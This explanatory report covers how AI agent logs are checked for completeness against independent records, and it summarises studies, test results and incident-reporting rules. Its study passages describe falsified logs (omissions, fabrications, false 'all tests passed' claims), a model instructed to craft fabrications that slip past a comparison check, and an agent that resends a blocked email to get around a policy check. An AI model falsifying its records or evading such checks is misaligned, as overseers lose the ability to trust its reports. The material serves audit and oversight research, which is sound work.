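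The proof also requires that an unapproved email could be sent without changing the independent records that the auditor reads. If every outgoing email has to pass through a gateway outside the insurer's control, and the auditor has the gateway's log, the auditor can tell the two Mondays apart. Completeness can therefore be proved, but only with evidence from outside the sealed log. An auditor can use an anchored chain to detect that records disappeared after the anchor, but not to determine the capture rate, which is the share of events recorded in the first place.

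### Whether sequence numbers solve it

Sequence numbers reveal only records that go missing after the harness has numbered them. If the harness never records an email, that email gets no number, and the series has no gap.

Sequence numbers are much stronger evidence that a log is complete if someone other than the log's owner assigns them. Ali and colleagues' outside record count would catch a shortened log, but it counts only the records the owner wrote. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording programs, called witnesses, that run outside the agents' control. The witnesses cover five channels: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task handovers. Each witness numbers and chains the events on its channel and continuously publishes fingerprints. If someone then drops the record of a tool call, the next number reveals the gap.

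When a writer that the agent doesn't control assigns the log's numbers, the completeness proof no longer depends on the agent's own numbering. An omission then leaves a gap in an independent record. The numbering makes the gap easy to find, but the gap would not appear without the outside writer.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the channels that have a witness, as Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge. If the insurer's agent sends the file through a webmail page in a browser, a witness on the mail tool has nothing to number. They want deployers to publish a signed list of covered channels and known uncovered ones before the system starts, so that an investigator can tell whether evidence has gone missing or nobody planned to collect it.

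A further weakness is that an insurer running both the agent and the witness can make the witness skip an event and its number together. Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder inside a single organisation's systems, and they rely on other organisations' records to expose the inconsistency. They propose this design but report no test of it. For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest special hardware that would let an outsider check that the recording gateway is running its published code unmodified. This would make it harder to switch the recorder off unnoticed, but actions that bypass the gateway would still leave no record there.

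## Checking a log against an independent record

Suppose the insurer's agent sends all its email through a mail gateway, a server that forwards outgoing messages, and another company runs that gateway. The gateway's list of deliveries is an independent record, an account of the same events that neither the harness nor the insurer can edit. An auditor can compare this list with the harness's log. Any delivery missing from the log is an omission. If the log contains an email that the gateway has no record of, the entry is either a fabrication, because nothing happened, or a rewrite, because something different happened.

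Monday's records might look like this:

| Time | Harness's log | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | Claim file to the customer | Claim file to the repair shop | Rewrite |
| 11:20 | Appointment to an assessor | Appointment to an assessor | Match |
| 14:45 | No entry | Photographs to a law firm | Omission |
| 16:10 | Reply to a complaint | No entry | Fabrication |

Both records contain three emails, so comparing daily totals would not reveal either error. A reviewer would have to check each log entry against the gateway to catch the invented reply at 16:10, and each gateway entry against the log to catch the missing photographs.

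Financial auditors have long checked records in both directions. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that an international auditing standard separates completeness from occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened. To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and trace it into the company's books.

A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. The harness may have recorded a real attempt to send the 16:10 reply, which the gateway rejected because the address was mistyped. The auditor also needs a way to pair entries, such as a shared identifier, or the recipient plus a fingerprint of the attachment. Otherwise she could confuse two similar emails.

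### Four places to keep the second record

A mail gateway's records can be used to check a log only for mail. Dai and colleagues looked for things every harness has to do and settled on two, calling the model and acting on its environment. The model provider may also keep its own copies of the calls.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface, through a program that relays the traffic | Every request and reply | Anything the harness never sends to the model |
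| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | What the user asked for, and effects on other machines |
| Mail gateway | Every email that passes through it | Other actions, and messages sent by another route |
| Model provider | Its own copy of requests and replies | Whatever the model interface misses, plus calls it did not store or has deleted |

Combining records from different places helps because each supplies context that another lacks. The operating system can record that a program deleted a file, while the model traffic contains the user's request, which may not have mentioned deleting anything. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links the two without changes to the agent's code. It reads the model traffic, which is encrypted in transit, and monitors events in the operating system.

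Delayed actions are harder to link to the agent that caused them. An agent can set up something that another program carries out hours after the agent has exited, and an observer that follows only the agent's own processes will miss it. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) label each file the agent writes and pass the label to any program that later opens the file. Their tool traced the delayed action back to the agent in both of their case studies, but they have not measured how often it makes a wrong link or misses a real one. It slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

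### What readers could tell from the log alone

*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, tests whether a careful reader can detect a false log unaided, which would make an independent record unnecessary. The paper first audits sixteen agent frameworks and finds that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model made these judgments from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. People did not re-check these particular judgments, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

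Dai and colleagues then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They used Claude Sonnet 5 for 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for 140, and GPT-5.5 for 84, which covered three of the harnesses.

Three models then read the logs from the first set of runs and correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging whether somebody had altered a log. For this test, Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or invented. Twenty volunteers also judged the copies. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

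The table includes a calculation that the study did not make. If a share $p$ of all logs is altered, and a reader flags a share $d$ of altered logs and a share $f$ of clean ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Correct flags if one log in ten is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
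| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean logs. Sonnet 5 was the most useful, yet it missed half of the alterations, and at this rate of tampering about half of the logs it flagged would be clean. Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations until Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, so less careful tampering would presumably be easier to notice.

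Omissions were especially hard to detect. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made a harness called aider falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a claim that every test had passed. They asked two of the models directly whether each log was faithful. Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek called 8 of those 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest logs. Neither model could really tell the difference, which is unsurprising because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine.

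The models did better with the invented claim, but only when they were asked whether the log was faithful. Sonnet 5 then flagged the claim in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. When Sonnet 5 was asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false claim as the agent's own report all 14 times. An investigator trying to work out why an agent misdirected an email is usually asking what happened, not whether the log is faithful.

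The models reading the logs also overestimated how independent their evidence was. Dai and colleagues had them quote the passages behind their answers and say which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models put that share at 87% to 96%, while a mechanical check of who had written each passage put it at 41% to 69%. Giving the models the independent record alongside the log changed how often they named the fault by no more than two percentage points on the first set of runs. Dai and colleagues relied on a program, not the models, to look for alterations using both records.

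### What the two-way comparison caught

The program splits a harness's log into units, such as one piece of the agent's text or the output of one tool, and searches for each unit in the independent record. This reverse check finds fabrications and rewrites. A second search looks in the log for the contents of the independent record and finds omissions. Each log format needs a short splitting rule, and some need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

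| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its own log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
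| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row is the clearest comparison with a sealed log. All 28 falsified logs passed Aider's hash-chain check, but comparing them with the independent record revealed that every one had been falsified. This is also the easiest test, since Dai and colleagues knew what they had falsified.

The third row is closer to an auditor's position. The program read one log at a time, from runs that Dai and colleagues had not used to develop the rules for splitting most of the formats. It found 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. The false-alarm rate is much less certain because it depends on which exemptions are used. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs, so an auditor with that list would have wrongly suspected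 nearly a third of them. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause: the harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the record at the model interface doesn't contain it. With the full list of exemptions, part of which Dai and colleagues wrote after reading these logs, the check flagged one clean log.

Dai and colleagues fixed all rules and exemptions before the first GPT-5.5 run. They also blocked every network route except the program that relayed and recorded the model traffic, so the harness could not bypass it. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. To rule out that the check was too loose to flag anything, they compared 199 clean logs with the independent record of a different task, and it flagged every one.

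Zero false alarms in 84 logs does not rule out a small false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $q$ and the logs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is $(1-q)^{84}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 3.5%. The data are therefore compatible with rates up to about 3.5%, or somewhat higher because the 84 runs repeat the same fourteen tasks. At 3.5%, an insurer whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day would have to investigate 350 false alarms daily.

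Dai and colleagues also set up 14 runs in which the harness reported any failed test as passed, both to the model and in its log. The record at the model interface then contains the same false results as the log, so an insurer that recorded only its model traffic could not detect them by comparing the two. The operating system had separately stored each test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. Checking the log against these codes revealed the false results in all 11 runs with a failed test, and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

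To test the comparison against a knowledgeable attacker, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the independent record, and asked it to add fabrications that the check would miss. It made 100 attempts in two rounds, of which the original check caught 65 and missed 35. After the first round, they repaired the check, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second, although they had told the attacker about the change. However, the repaired check also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, where the original had flagged none. Two rounds against one model don't show that a more capable attacker would fail.

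### SWE-agent's missing calls

The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs from the GPT-5.5 runs. All 15 came from SWE-agent, which nobody had tampered with but which discards replies it cannot handle. GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls through SWE-agent, and 37 of them (9%) are absent from the saved logs. SWE-agent dropped 21 because the model had sent several calls at once and 14 because a call contained an argument it did not accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. The missing calls were spread over 19 of the 28 runs, and the search missed four of the affected logs because it ignores some small discrepancies.

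How often this happened depended heavily on the model. The comparison found 4 misleading logs out of 28 when SWE-agent ran with Sonnet 5, 12 out of 28 with DeepSeek and 15 out of 28 with GPT-5.5, all on the same version of the harness. A deployer that has checked its log for completeness may therefore need to repeat the check after switching to a newer model, even if it changes nothing else.

Across all 365 unaltered logs in the three main sets, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Most harnesses produced reliable logs most of the time. But nothing in the 33 logs distinguished them from the rest, so they could only be identified by checking them against the independent record.

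### Copies that the model provider holds

Whoever keeps the independent record could falsify it too. If the insurer records its own model traffic, a regulator has two records, but both come from the same company. The insurer could not alter a copy held by the model provider.

Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched their own record byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings with either set of records. For the other two harnesses, which receive the model's replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%). All of those copies matched, but the other 158 calls had no outside confirmation.

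Dai and colleagues looked up each call in these copies by its identifier, which cannot show whether the operator's record is complete. A match shows that nobody changed that call, but an operator that deleted a call from its own record could also withhold the identifier, so nobody would look the call up. To detect the deletion, the regulator would need a full list of calls from the provider.

This check also works only while the provider still has its copies, which Dai and colleagues fetched within 24 hours. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days, older logs can't be checked against them, and under a zero-data-retention agreement the provider may never have had any records. A provider's copy is not independent if the provider runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

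### Three verdicts on one claim

An auditor who has two records still has to decide what they prove. Yue Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which a firm says of its document agent, "a person approves every external email". They invented the records for teaching and ran no agent.

The statement is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which emails it covers, what counts as approval, or where the evidence is. Yue Zhao and colleagues require four things to be specified before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records the auditor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must have approved a grant before the email went out.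 A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and it can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

Three separate writers supply the evidence. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records the deliveries. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers, and each email met the policy.
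- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email violated it.
- **Undecidable:** the records do neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

She starts with the agent's settings, which allow it to email any address and include an approval step. The settings show what the agent could do but not what it sent, so she can't yet tell whether the claim is true.

The evidence for the first email is complete. The agent's log lists a grant, the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the message four seconds later with a matching fingerprint. This email met the policy, but the claim covers all of March, so the auditor has to check the other emails too.

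The second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the message, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers it. This email therefore contradicts the claim, regardless of what happened during the rest of the month. The confirmation does not satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the server, because the agent's own software wrote it. This finding does not establish what the user intended when confirming.

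The agent's log lists no grant for the third email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have been in the lost log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor marks the email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

The last check compares the two records in both directions. The gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and hash-chained log lists only three, even though it passes verification. The server has no grant for the extra email. The agent may have sent it in violation of the claim and left it out of the log, or a person may have used the same account, in which case the claim doesn't apply because it covers only the agent's emails. Whether the email is a violation is undecidable until another record shows who sent it, such as a gateway record of which program had connected.

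None of these situations supports the claim for the whole month. Suppose instead that the gateway had delivered 40 such emails in March and the server held a matching earlier grant for each. This would support the claim, provided that the gateway's log was complete and no email could leave by another route. If the server's record for even one of the 40 were lost, the claim would be undecidable. A single email would contradict the claim if the agent had sent it and a complete server log had no grant for it.

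A missing field can have the same effect as a missing log. *Auditable Agents* shows that if a rule depends on a field the harness doesn't record, an auditor can't determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many other records there are. In one of its examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then sends a modified version with a person's approval. If the log contains only the second email, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the check.

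The insurer's case would depend on who records the approvals. If a workflow system outside the agent team's control holds a complete list of approvals, and the gateway log shows that the agent sent the repair shop an email with no matching approval, the two records contradict any claim that a person approved every email. If the team that runs the agent also writes the only approval records, a regulator could never count that claim as supported, because the team could have added approvals that nobody gave.

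### Where the evidence and the method run out

The results come from programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes and ran in five harnesses, with one research team operating everything. Agents that work for days would produce longer logs and probably new kinds of harmless mismatch, each of which would need an exemption. This work includes no comparable test of a mail gateway, so the insurer could use the method but not the detection rates.

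Even a well-placed record misses actions that don't pass through a point it observes. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, the only rewrite that went undetected was in a final tool output, which was never sent back to the model. For such outputs, the operating system's record includes the program's exit code but not the text it produced.

Independence is also a matter of degree. In the P-7 example, the firm's own IT department supplies the gateway's log. This protects against a mistake or a cover-up by the team that runs the agent, but the firm's management could still order both teams to change their records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that any statement that an agent's action was "verified" identify who checked it, what evidence they used, and how separate they were from whoever acted. Where full independence is impossible, the statement should also give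 the assumptions that both sides share.

The extra storage is manageable but not trivial. On the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the independent record needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. Dai and colleagues used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the team kept each version. At those ratios, an insurer with 100 GB of logs would need 108 GB of additional storage, or 278 GB if it kept every version. The delay was negligible, at about a thousandth of a second per model call.

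Privacy is the more serious drawback, because a full record of the model traffic creates a second copy of the log's sensitive data, possibly at another company. Yue Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the approval rule, the gateway could store the recipient, the time and a fingerprint of the attachment, but not the attachment itself. However, Dai and colleagues caught altered messages by comparing their text, and those three fields alone could not reveal a change to the wording of an email in the log.

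## How logging designs are tested

Comparing the insurer's log with the mail gateway's list every day might not show how well the log works during a hailstorm or a network failure, because neither happens on most days. To find out, testers list every event that should reach the log, then cause the fault on purpose.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Capture rate by severity | Events of one severity that reached the destination, divided by those that happened |
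| Delay | Time from the event to the record's arrival, or to the report, by a clock outside the tested system |
| Gaps noticed | Missing records that the software itself reported as missing, divided by all missing records |
| False gap alarms | Reported gaps where nothing was missing |
| Duplicates | Extra copies that reached the receiver |
| Overhead | Extra time and storage compared with a run without logging |
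| Reconstruction | Share of events that an investigator can explain from the surviving records alone |

The capture rate should be split by severity because a log can capture nearly all events and still miss many of the incidents, as in the overload example. Overhead should also be measured because a logging system can avoid losing events by slowing down the rest of the system, as auditd did in Sekar and colleagues' stress tests.

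### A fault-injection test

Suppose testers build a copy of the insurer's system with fictitious customers and a mail server that delivers nothing to the outside world. A script supplies the model's replies, so they know in advance what the agent will do. The test then takes eight steps:

1. They list 2,000 events for each hour of the test, 20 of them unapproved emails, and keep the list where the harness can't reach it. They also decide what will count as a match before the first run, as Dai and colleagues did for their GPT-5.5 runs.
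2. They run the system for an hour without a fault.
3. They stop the log server for 40 minutes and start it again.
4. They cut the network for an hour, which is longer than the harness's buffer of 1,500 records can cover.
5. They slow the log server to 100 records a minute and send a whole hour's events within one minute, so that the buffer fills. Twelve of the unapproved emails come at the end of the rush, where an attacker would put them.
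6. They set the harness's clock back two days for nine minutes.
7. They crash and restart the harness ten times, each time just after it has sent an unapproved email and before it has written the record.
8. They wait until the harness has finished resending, then compare their list with what arrived, in both directions.

The results below are invented.

| Fault | Events captured, of 2,000 | Unapproved emails captured, of 20 | Missing records noticed | False gap alarms | Duplicates | Median delay |
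|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20 | None missing | 0 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Log server stopped | 2,000 | 20 | None missing | 0 | 12 | 10 minutes |
| Network cut | 1,500 | 15 | 500 of 500 | 0 | 8 | 45 minutes |
| Buffer filled | 1,600 | 8 | 400 of 400 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 minutes |
| Clock set back | 2,000, but 300 misdated | 20 | None missing | 0 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Ten crashes | 1,990 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 | 30 | 2 seconds |

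The log captured 92% of all events but only 78% of the unapproved emails. The software detected 900 of the 910 missing records, and the ten it missed were all unapproved emails. The harness had crashed before assigning them sequence numbers, so they left no gap in the sequence. To fix this, the harness could write one record when it is about to send an email and another afterwards. A crash between the two would then leave the first record without a match, which someone could investigate.

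Setting the clock back did not lose any records or trigger an alarm, but a search of the log for the day of the test would miss 300 records. If the testers had calculated delay from the log's timestamps, those records would also have seemed to take two days to arrive.

The median delay for the network cut counts the 500 missing records as never arriving. Leaving them out would lower the median to 37.5 minutes, so losing records would make the log look faster.

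The 92% doesn't predict an ordinary year either, because a real log is not under attack or cut off for five hours out of six. If the insurer expects ten hours of network failure a year, the network failure row should count for ten of the year's 8,760 hours.

Software for parts of such a test already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can, for example, delay a message from a planning agent to a coding agent. The tool labels the affected step in the trace as an injected fault and records the length of the delay. These labels help with debugging, but losing the trace means losing them too, so testers still need their own list of injected faults. They would also have to remove the labels before giving the trace to an investigator whose skill they want to measure.

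A log can pass every delivery test and still not show what failed. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 200 systems made up of small cooperating services, then injected 13 kinds of fault, which produced 1,615 failures. The systems did write logs, but these contained explicit evidence of the fault in only 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the code. Giving the coding agents written guidance on logging raised the best result to only 16.5%. The study tested ordinary cloud services rather than agent harnesses, but a deployer that lets a coding agent write its harness should probably check for the same weakness.

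### Seeded test events in live systems

A laboratory copy leaves out the insurer's staff, its real traffic and any recent changes to its settings. To include them, the insurer can plant known, harmless events in the live system. For example, a script might email a fictitious customer's file through the harness, without approval, to an address the insurer owns. The tester then checks whether the harness recorded the email, whether the record reached storage and stayed there, whether anyone recognized it as an incident, and whether anyone drafted a report.

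The staff who review incidents shouldn't know which events are fictitious. Someone outside their team has to keep a list of those events and stop any draft report about them before it reaches the regulator, unless the regulator has agreed to take part in the test.

Testers can also inject faults into live systems, though this is riskier. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of methods for recovering from failures, recommends doing this to check that alerts work. It advises starting with a small part of the system and having a way to undo the fault.

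If the insurer seeds 300 events and all of them reach the end of the path, the miss rate could still be above zero. As with the 84 clean logs that Dai and colleagues checked, the 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which the chance of no miss in $n$ independent trials falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%. A single miss would raise it to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

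The trials have to be independent. If the insurer sends its 300 events in 30 batches of ten, and each batch gets through or fails as a whole, it has run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%. Sending one event a day would come much closer to independence but would take ten months.

The bound also applies only to events like the seeded ones, under similar conditions. If a test sends 300 unapproved emails through the mail tool on quiet nights, the bound doesn't cover emails that an agent sends through webmail in a browser, or any email sent at a busier time, such as during a hailstorm.

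### The same intrusions with different logs missing

Both kinds of test mainly measure whether records arrive. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much an investigator of computer intrusions can still work out when some records are missing. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, of which less than 0.07% came from the attacks. Each investigator was an AI agent that received three leads, only one of them related to the attack, searched the logs, and wrote a report citing individual records.

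Fixed rules determine which combinations of records prove each of the attacker's actions. For example, proving that the web server created a file may take one record showing that process 4120 created the file and another showing that process 4120 was the web server. About 70% of the actions that the full logs could prove needed at least two records.

Wang and colleagues then removed records in six ways. Their main study covers ten of the attacks and eleven language models.

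| Condition | What is missing | Actions the logs can still prove | Change in share proved by the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | 97.3% | Baseline |
| Endpoint only | Separate network logs | 85.3% | −1.6 points |
| Network only | Logs from the computers themselves | 37.3% | +5.8 points |
| Short retention | All but 4 to 8 hours of history, depending on the source | 65.3% | −2.2 points |
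| Sampling | About half of the groups of related network records | 94.7% | +0.5 points |
| Targeted suppression | Records needed to prove one chosen action | 85.3% | −3.1 points |
| Matched removal | The same number of harmless background records | 97.3% | −2.9 points |

The third column measures how much could be proved from the logs. The last column measures how well the investigators did, because it compares only actions that were provable from each set of logs. Losing the computers' own logs reduced what anyone could prove by far the most, followed by short retention. The results don't support sampling an agent's usage log, even though sampling appeared to do almost no harm, because that test left the computers' logs intact.

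The last column changes little, but the set of actions proved changed much more. When the network logs were removed, the models' reports no longer proved 44 of the 124 actions they had proved before (about 35%), but they proved 37 others. In one run with full logs, an agent found proof that the web server had created a malicious file. With only endpoint logs, the agent searched for a web log that no longer existed and never found the proof, which was still in the endpoint logs.

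Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. After matched removal, which took away no needed evidence, the reports still lost 21 of 81 actions, or 26%. The average for the eleven models also doesn't hold for every system. Wang and colleagues separately compared four harnesses running one model, MiniMax-M3, and found that losing network logs lowered the share proved by 25 percentage points. Each of these comparisons uses three to seven independent attacks, so a different selection could easily change the exact figures.

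The models also left much of the evidence they found out of their reports. On average, they found enough records to prove 44.3% of the provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra found proof of 80.3% and cited it for 50.8%. An insurer that used such an agent to draft incident reports could therefore have a nearly complete log and still send the regulator an incomplete account.

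### Records that exist but don't answer the question

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures how badly auditing shortcuts can fail, such as checking that a trace exists without reading it. The test has 64 invented cases, combining eight types of record with eight conditions. The records are complete in one condition, while in the others they lack something, such as the policy or the chain of approval, or contradict each other about who acted. The evidence in a case is sufficient only if it shows everything needed to explain the decision, including who acted, on whose authority and under which rule.

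| Check | Cases called sufficient, of 64 | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 |
| The record has a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| A signed or hash-chained entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four standard kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes the full check for its type | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's own scorer, question by question | 8 | 0 |

The first three checks accepted every case that lacked evidence of authority, which the insurer's investigator needs most. The last three made no mistakes at this level. Solozobov's scorer did no better than the two simpler strict checks, and it judged individual questions correctly only 56% of the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using the shortcuts than for using the scorer.

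All of these results come from synthetic records. Solozobov designed the cases, the rules for removing evidence and the rules for labeling what remained, and no human reviewer checked the labels. Two automated labeling passes agreed perfectly, but they applied the same rules, so their agreement shows only that the software runs consistently.

The 75% error rate for "a trace exists" also depends on the mix of cases, 56 of which were designed to be insufficient. If half of the cases were complete and the rest kept the same mix of defects, the rate would be 43%. Solozobov acknowledges that the test can't estimate how often such gaps occur in deployed systems.

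### What real incidents add

Reviews of past incidents provide the real failures that synthetic tests lack. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 severe incidents at Microsoft's model-serving platform and found that automatic alerts caught 115 (74%) before a customer complained. They also found that gaps in monitoring delayed detection and prolonged the effects, particularly at endpoints (the addresses that receive requests for a model) with little traffic and where alert thresholds were too permissive. Endpoints with few requests also produce few errors, so an alert that requires a set number of errors takes longer to go off.

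The study doesn't establish how much longer, because its published times run from the start of an incident to its mitigation and don't separate out detection. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to manual repairs rather than late alerts. They assigned only six of the 156 incidents to the category that covers monitoring and other operational failures, but a monitoring gap can also prolong an incident with a different cause.

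*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also conducted at Microsoft, compares incidents in generative AI services with those in other cloud services. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services, against 13.7% in the others. Monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate.

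Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high share of human reports. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from ones built for other software. Such monitors may miss bad answers, which users often reported. Their data end in February 2024, so newer monitors may do better.

Neither study can measure a capture rate, because Microsoft's database omits incidents that nobody noticed. If there were 50 unnoticed severe incidents, the share caught by automatic alerts would be 56% (115 of 206) instead of 74% (115 of 156).

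### How much of the path the tests cover

| Method | Events the tester knows about | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | All of them | Why records get lost, and whether a repair works | How often faults occur, and what staff do |
| Seeded live test | The seeded ones | The capture rate for those events, with real software and staff | Events unlike the seeded ones |
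| Incident review | Those that somebody noticed | How real failures came to light, and how long they lasted | Incidents that nobody noticed |

None of the published tests described here follows an event from the harness to a regulator. The stress tests of audit tools end with the stored log. Wang and colleagues start from stored logs and end with an investigator's report, while Solozobov tests only the records. The two Microsoft studies run from detection to repair. None of the studies includes a person deciding whether to notify a regulator or a regulator opening the message, so tests like these would not have measured the day and a half that OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread.

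A company or regulator may have run such a test without publishing it. The insurer and the regulator would need to cooperate. The insurer could seed an unapproved email and let its staff handle it as they normally would. A few people at the regulator would know the email's identifier and note when the report reached someone with the power to act. But the insurer has no reason to hide a fictitious email, so even a perfect result would not show whether it reports real ones that could get it fined.

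## When a logged event must be reported

Even if the insurer's log passes every test and accurately records the forwarded email, a regulator will learn nothing from it until people at the insurer take four more steps. Someone has to notice the record, or set up a program that does. Someone has to classify the event, for instance as a data breach, a software fault or an AI incident. A lawyer or compliance officer then has to decide whether it meets a legal threshold for reporting, and if it does, someone has to file a report before the deadline.

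The event's classification determines which law applies. In the EU, the email would be a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation. The insurer would have 72 hours after becoming aware of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put the customer at risk. In the US, as CNA explained on 16 September 2026, all 50 states have laws requiring companies to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. None of the AI-specific rules below would require the insurer to report the email. An authority could therefore learn that bank details went to the wrong address but not that an AI agent sent them in violation of an approval rule.

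### Triggers and deadlines in four AI rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable models can sign the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet the Act's duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

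| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
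| Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk is involved in one of the same harms, or in a serious cybersecurity breach | Providers that signed | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Since 1 January 2026 |
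| RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined identically | Frontier developer | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so providers should have little or nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027. For now, the Code is the most important European rule on reporting.

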